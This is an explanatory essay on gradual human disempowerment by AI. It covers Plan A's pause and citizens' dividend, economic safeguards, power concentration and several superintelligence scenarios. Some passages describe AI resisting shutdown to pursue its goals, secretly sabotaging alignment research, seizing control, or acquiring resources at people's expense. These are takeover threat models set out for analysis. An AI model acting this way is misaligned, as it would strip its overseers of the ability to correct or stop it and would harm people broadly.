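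Plan A is meant to let people keep their influence even if they lose their jobs. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, and many companies in several countries have AI of similar ability. AI companies also have to publish how they train their models, which would make it harder to hide political bias in a system that millions of people consult. It is uncertain whether people would keep real influence, because no society has tried to preserve it with so few people working.

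The plan also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. Its authors put the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even then. The timetable may already be too slow, because the AI Futures Project's own forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In the interview, a president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, and the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare.

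A pause that broke down could be worse than no pause. Chips would keep accumulating during the pause, and Kokotajlo thinks a new race might begin with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as the old one had. People could then suffer years of displacement followed by an extremely fast takeoff. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's newer data centres if the agreement collapsed.

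*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes Davidson's concern that the extra chips could cause an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise happen. The reviewer replies that the danger may depend less on speed than on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins, and that the pause would give them more time to learn about it.

### What would have to accompany a pause?

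One option is to slow displacement directly. Plan A limits how many robots and AI chips each country may add, and companies have to buy permits. The reviewer quotes a permit price of about $200,000 per robot in 2032. Spread over five years, that adds $40,000 a year to each robot's cost. A robot that would otherwise cost $20,000 a year would then cost $60,000, more than a worker who costs $50,000.

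However, these limits are loose enough to let robot and chip production quadruple each year, and nearly everyone in the scenario still loses their job within about five years. The reviewer also expects a large employment shock by about 2031 if governments do nothing, so limits that begin in 2032 would come too late. Tighter limits would protect more jobs but reduce the growth that is supposed to pay for the dividend.

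Displaced workers would need an income too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes an Anthropic proposal to increase support as unemployment rises. It starts with investment accounts and insurance against lower wages, adds longer or more generous unemployment benefits in a recession, and introduces payments to everyone only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. This avoids spending heavily on a problem that may not appear. But people could lose their influence even if unemployment never rose enough to trigger the payments.

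Plan A's dividend depends on extraordinary growth. According to Astral Codex Ten, it begins at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Paying every American $25,000 today would take about a quarter of GDP, which would be politically very difficult. If AI displaced workers quickly but the economy grew slowly, the government would have to fund the dividend from a much smaller economy than the plan expects.

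Payments may also stop if recipients have no power to insist on them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the wealth by how much control they give people over the machines that produce it. With a basic income, citizens control those machines only by voting in elections. A state investment fund also gives the government a shareholder's vote in AI companies. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.

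Trammell and Ho's most extreme option gives each citizen some equipment with a switch to turn it off. Citizens could then stop production together, as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of doing this badly and use the idea mainly to show what direct control would mean.

Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, including pensioners and disabled people, which suggests that ordinary payments could last. But those countries, like oil-rich Norway, still need workers.

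Sanders and Casar's summary of the superintelligence ban includes no measures for displaced workers. Sanders has separately proposed a bill to create a public fund. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that this bill would impose a 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. Passing the ban without something like the fund could leave people with little claim on AI companies' profits during a long period of displacement.

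Money and shares would not preserve the skills people need to take decisions back from AI. During a pause, governments could pay for training in professions that students were abandoning, and require banks, hospitals and ministries to test whether their human reviewers still catch AI's mistakes. They would have to begin early, because in the auditing example, a government that waited until the number of auditors fell would be ten years late.

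## Would superintelligence stop the loss of human power or complete it?

The timing argument is only reassuring if superintelligence leaves people in control. Suppose people would gradually lose their influence by 2041, and superintelligence arrives in 2031. If it seizes power in 2032, people lose their influence nine years sooner.

What happens depends mainly on whose wishes the superintelligence follows and whether it has rivals.

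| Outcome | Gradual disempowerment | Who has power |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence serves people broadly | Stops | People in general |
| A few people control aligned superintelligence | Gives way to power concentration | Those few |
| Misaligned superintelligence takes control | Gives way to a sudden takeover | AI |
| Many superintelligences compete | Speeds up | Disputed: AI or its owners |

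### If superintelligence serves people broadly

If a superintelligence did what people in general want, and voters could change its instructions, it could warn voters about laws that would take away their influence, help governments tax AI companies, and work out agreements that rival countries would keep. Firms and governments would then be under much less pressure to cut people out of decisions, and gradual disempowerment would stop.

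People would probably still leave most decisions to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes such delegation from disempowerment, because people who delegate decisions can often still change the goals, the rules or who has authority. For example, airline passengers don't fly the plane, but they choose where to go, and a regulator can ground the airline.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks it could even be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their goals might achieve them much better than they could.

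But the right to overrule an AI gives people little control if they depend on that AI to tell them when to overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster institutions. If several independent developers offered such delegates, a voter could at least compare their advice.

An early arrival would help in this case, because the owners of a superintelligence built in 2031 might still need workers and soldiers, who could insist that it serve everyone. By 2041, the owners might need neither. But an early arrival doesn't guarantee that the public would use its bargaining power before losing it.

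### If a few people control it

Aligned AI could serve a single company's executives just as faithfully as the public. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma, because research that reduces the risk of misaligned AI taking power from everyone can increase the risk of aligned AI giving the people who control it more power than anyone has ever had.

Power is still fairly widely spread. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, who sometimes refuse orders. An AI workforce that always obeyed would remove this limit on their power.

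Power could become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar described one way this might happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits. A small group decides the country's foreign policy and investments and shapes what everyone else believes. Few voters object, because they are getting richer.

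*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states that want more international influence will drive the development of the most powerful AI and want it to serve their own interests. States with other priorities would lose influence to them. Unless the public insists on sharing control, a narrow group therefore seems more likely than the general public to control superintelligence.

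For most people, power concentration might feel much like gradual disempowerment, but the remedies differ. Limits on what any one company or official can do with AI would help against power concentration, but they would do much less about competition that pushes every company to hand its decisions to AI.

### Would the people at the top keep their power?

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people in charge could eventually lose control. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this when their paper appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, arguing that people with aligned AI would ask it for advice. If it told a company's directors that a planned reorganisation would leave them powerless, they would choose a different plan. Their own wish to keep power would be enough to make them do this, so they wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone else.

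Greenblatt also expects that people who couldn't keep up with events could have AI represent them. He therefore worries much more about some people using AI to seize power than about everyone losing power.

Kulveit thinks this overstates how much control leaders have. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often more like its servant. He expects an institution's AI to serve the institution. If the US government's AI served the state as a whole, officials would rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight.

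His example of empty authority is the British monarchy. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has little say over taxes or government spending. Another reader objected that British monarchs did not lose their power so peacefully. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. If people lost power to AI in the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control.

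Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also thinks that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the danger worse, whereas people might organise against AI well before it could replace them. Such resistance could protect human influence, but it would be much less likely to succeed once a government had an automated army.

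Others who disagreed with Greenblatt argued that if AI can simulate a long meeting in seconds, a company that waits a week for its directors to consider the AI's advice will fall behind its competitors. Greenblatt answered that the directors could let AI make every decision and still control what happens to the profits. He thinks that keeping AI loyal to its owners might set them back once, but would not put them at a lasting disadvantage.

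Over time, slower growth can reduce a group's share of wealth far more than a one-time loss. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth, and only one takes steps to keep people in control. If those steps cost that group a fifth of its wealth once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it keeps 44% of the total indefinitely. If the steps instead limit its growth to 40% a year while the other group grows by 50%, its share falls to a third after ten years and to 3% after fifty.

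Companies could have to keep choosing between safety and performance. Suppose an AI offers to design a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A company that accepts ten such offers has about a 35% chance that every successor is aligned, but refusing any of them might put it out of business.

Greenblatt makes a good case that powerful people would try to keep their power and would have excellent help. Whether they would succeed depends on who can change the AI's instructions. A minister who can redirect the ministry's AI has real power. But if the change needs approval from a dozen other AI-run offices, Kulveit's description is probably closer to the truth.

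### Can obedient AI make up for a lack of wisdom?

AI advice only helps people who ask for it and are willing to hear the answer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same LessWrong discussion that there may be a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that merely satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. Someone may care more about keeping a cherished belief than about learning that it is wrong, and an obedient AI would not challenge it.

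Byrnes wasn't sure what to conclude. There is some reason for hope, because someone who dislikes where things are heading can ask an AI what to do about it. Developers could also build AI that tries to make its users wiser. But this AI would deliberately change what people want, so people would no longer be fully in control. Its developers would also have to get its idea of wisdom right the first time.

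Good advice might also fail if only some people take it. Suppose ten companies are neglecting safety to keep up with each other. If five let their AI systems negotiate an agreement and the other five refuse, the race continues, and the five that agreed may fall behind.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that access to aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts it would be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as may have happened before the First World War.

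He also doubts that governments would let everyone have AI that is entirely on their side. An AI that could organise a very effective protest against a bad government might also be able to organise a coup. A government might therefore keep fully obedient AI for itself and give the public restricted versions, which would be less help to the people with the most reason to resist it.

### Would money and taxes protect everyone else?

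Davidson thinks people could remain economically powerful even if nobody worked. If AI did all the work and received no wages, all income would go to the people who own capital, such as shares and land. They could use AI to invest their money. A family with $100,000 in shares would have $1 million if the economy grew tenfold and their shares kept pace.

If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson thinks competition might prevent them from saving much. Suppose an AI earns $30 an hour for work that requires $2 of computing power. More copies would enter the market until the pay fell close to $2, and each copy would spend nearly everything it earned on computing power. If AI systems still made large profits, governments could tax more than half of those profits and give the money to people.

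This would protect people with capital far better than people without it. The family with $100,000 would become rich, while one with no savings would depend on the government. Davidson accepts that economic power could become very concentrated as a result.

Kulveit replied that property and tax revenue are secure only as long as the state protects them. Today, someone who loses their savings can usually still earn a living. If AI did all the work, that person could starve, so people would depend far more on a state that no longer needed them. It may also be hard to own the right assets while technology transforms the economy. Another reply noted that the law often keeps ordinary Americans and Canadians from investing in private companies, where much of the growth may happen.

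Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Someone with $400,000 earning 5% would receive $20,000 a year. This income would be more secure because the government wouldn't have to vote for a new payment each year, though a later government could still repeal the law or seize the money.

Davidson's third protection is truthful AI. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if their AI warned them in time. There may be only a few dozen of these leaders, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements.

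Davidson guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That guess covers only cases where nobody keeps power. If a hundred people controlled the world and eight billion had no influence, he would count that as power concentration. His estimate therefore shouldn't comfort most people, since it gives them reason to worry about power concentration instead.

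### If misaligned superintelligence takes control

A misaligned superintelligence that overpowered humanity would end gradual disempowerment by taking whatever power people still had. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that activating such a system would be irreversible, because people could never regain control of it or change its goals. An AI with almost any goal, from curing diseases to making paperclips, would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because surviving and gaining power would help it achieve that goal.

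An early arrival could protect people from a slow loss of influence but make a sudden loss more likely, because researchers would have less time to learn how to align superintelligence. If they need until 2035, superintelligence would be much safer in 2041 than in 2031.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned AI much stronger than people might not take everything. Suppose a community can produce 100 units of goods but needs only 20 to survive. If the AI takes everything above 20, people have no reason to produce more than that, and the AI gets nothing. If it takes 40 and leaves them 60, they keep working and both sides do better.

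This argument works only if people produce something useful to the AI that it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. If AI-run factories could make 1,000 units with the same land and energy, people's threat to stop working would be empty. The argument offers most hope for a period when AI is powerful but still needs human labour. That period might be short, since a superintelligence could presumably design machines to replace the remaining workers.

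### Could AI stay slightly misaligned?

AI might also pursue goals slightly different from what people want, without seeking power. Davidson considers this the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting the leading companies' systems. To compete, people have to use superintelligent AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own purposes and gives them the rest. Anyone who refuses to use it ends up with even less.

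He doubts AI would stay in this middle range for long. Companies could assign millions of superintelligent AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. In three years, each would do what would take a person over 300 years of thinking. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress.

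If AIs made no progress on alignment research, one explanation would be that they were secretly sabotaging it. They might then take over long before gradual disempowerment was complete. So Davidson thinks AI would probably either become much better aligned or pose a risk of takeover.

But more researchers won't necessarily solve the problem. A company can easily check whether a program written by an AI runs, but it can't easily check whether an AI's economic plan will be good for people in thirty years. Davidson acknowledges that alignment might keep getting harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex. Another critic added that a company might know how to align its AI but choose not to if the aligned AI performed much worse than competitors' systems.

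Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developer wanted and settled conflicting wishes reasonably well. He accepts that it wouldn't happen if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Research could easily achieve the first kind of alignment without the second.

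### If many superintelligences compete

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay from LessWrong, argues that ordinary human life would probably end even if there were many superintelligences and no single person or AI could take over. It assumes that AI is fairly friendly at first, that experiments on weaker AI teach people a lot about stronger AI, and that good defences stop any one system from suddenly seizing control. It also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no authority governs all the AI systems.

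The essay's main argument is about evolution. People can copy and modify digital minds easily, so many kinds would soon exist. Some would try to acquire as many resources as possible, and these would come to outnumber the others. Suppose AI systems that double their holdings every year start with 1% of all resources, while all other holdings grow by 50% a year. These systems would own half of all resources after 16 years and 99% after 32.

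At first, this might not hurt anyone, because the solar system would have plenty of unused material and energy. Once these ran out, AI systems could expand only by taking resources from someone else, and people would be the easiest to take them from. The essay compares this with industrial empires, which repeatedly took land from weaker peoples even though their citizens had ordinary human feelings. Its guess is that most biological people would be dead 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, though this includes some cases where they become digital minds, perhaps not entirely by choice.

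If superintelligence arrived in 2031, the end would come 10 to 80 years later, between 2041 and 2111. The essay calls 80 years very unrealistic and its assumptions too optimistic. It presents the forecast as a moderately confident guess with a lot of uncertainty.

Keeping people alive might be cheap, though. Spending $3 a day on each of eight billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, less than a tenth of the world's output today. In an economy a hundred times as large, it would be less than a thousandth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AI systems with industry throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. Greenblatt similarly thinks that a few people who kept control could support everyone else without falling far behind their rivals.

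The cost would be much higher while AI industry still depended on Earth's land and power stations. People would also need more than food to live as well as they do now. And a low cost doesn't ensure that anyone will pay it, since many governments today could afford to help poor people and choose not to.

The superintelligences might see the danger and agree to limit their expansion. The essay says they probably could, but only if they acted while those that cared about people were still dominant. Because AI thinks so fast, a one-year delay could be like hundreds or thousands of years of human history. One reader replied that nobody watching a steam engine in 1712 could have planned for everything that followed, and that trying to plan the distant future now might make things worse.

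Mowshowitz expects a similar outcome even if AI does exactly what its users ask. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says people first have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to stay in control of a world in which AI is better than they are at essentially everything. He expects competition to make them hand AI more and more power, and he thinks they are unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

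The economist Tyler Cowen assumed that people would own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would deliberately let their AI act independently. An owner who can't safely interrupt a business may receive its profits for years without any say in what it does.

Competition between superintelligences would thus speed up gradual disempowerment. Firms would have better AI to replace people and make decisions, and displaced workers would have even less to offer. Greenblatt might still be right that some owners would keep control, but hardly anyone in this debate expects ordinary workers to keep their bargaining power.

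### Which of these disagreements are about timing?

Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree about whether leaders really control their institutions and whether owners of AI can keep control without falling behind. If superintelligence arrived ten years later, that would not settle either question, or the question of whether obedient AI makes people wiser.

In response to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that gradual, peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But the comparison is weaker if the new rulers are AI systems that might not feel anything, since the commoners who gained power were also human.

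Davidson's argument about slight misalignment depends on timing, because he expects AI researchers to have years to improve alignment while gradual disempowerment unfolds. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that people could lose control irrecoverably within one to five years, even if extinction took 10 to 20. If competition forces companies to hand over control within a year or two, the alignment research may come too late.

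Timing also affects how easily someone could seize power. Duvenaud expects people to lose influence gradually until much of the military runs on AI and citizens have weaker ties to the state. He thinks a faster loss of control, such as a coup, would probably follow. If superintelligence arrived before then, human soldiers and officials could still refuse to help a would-be dictator, but they would have much less chance of stopping a superintelligence that could quickly build its own machines or persuade them to cooperate.
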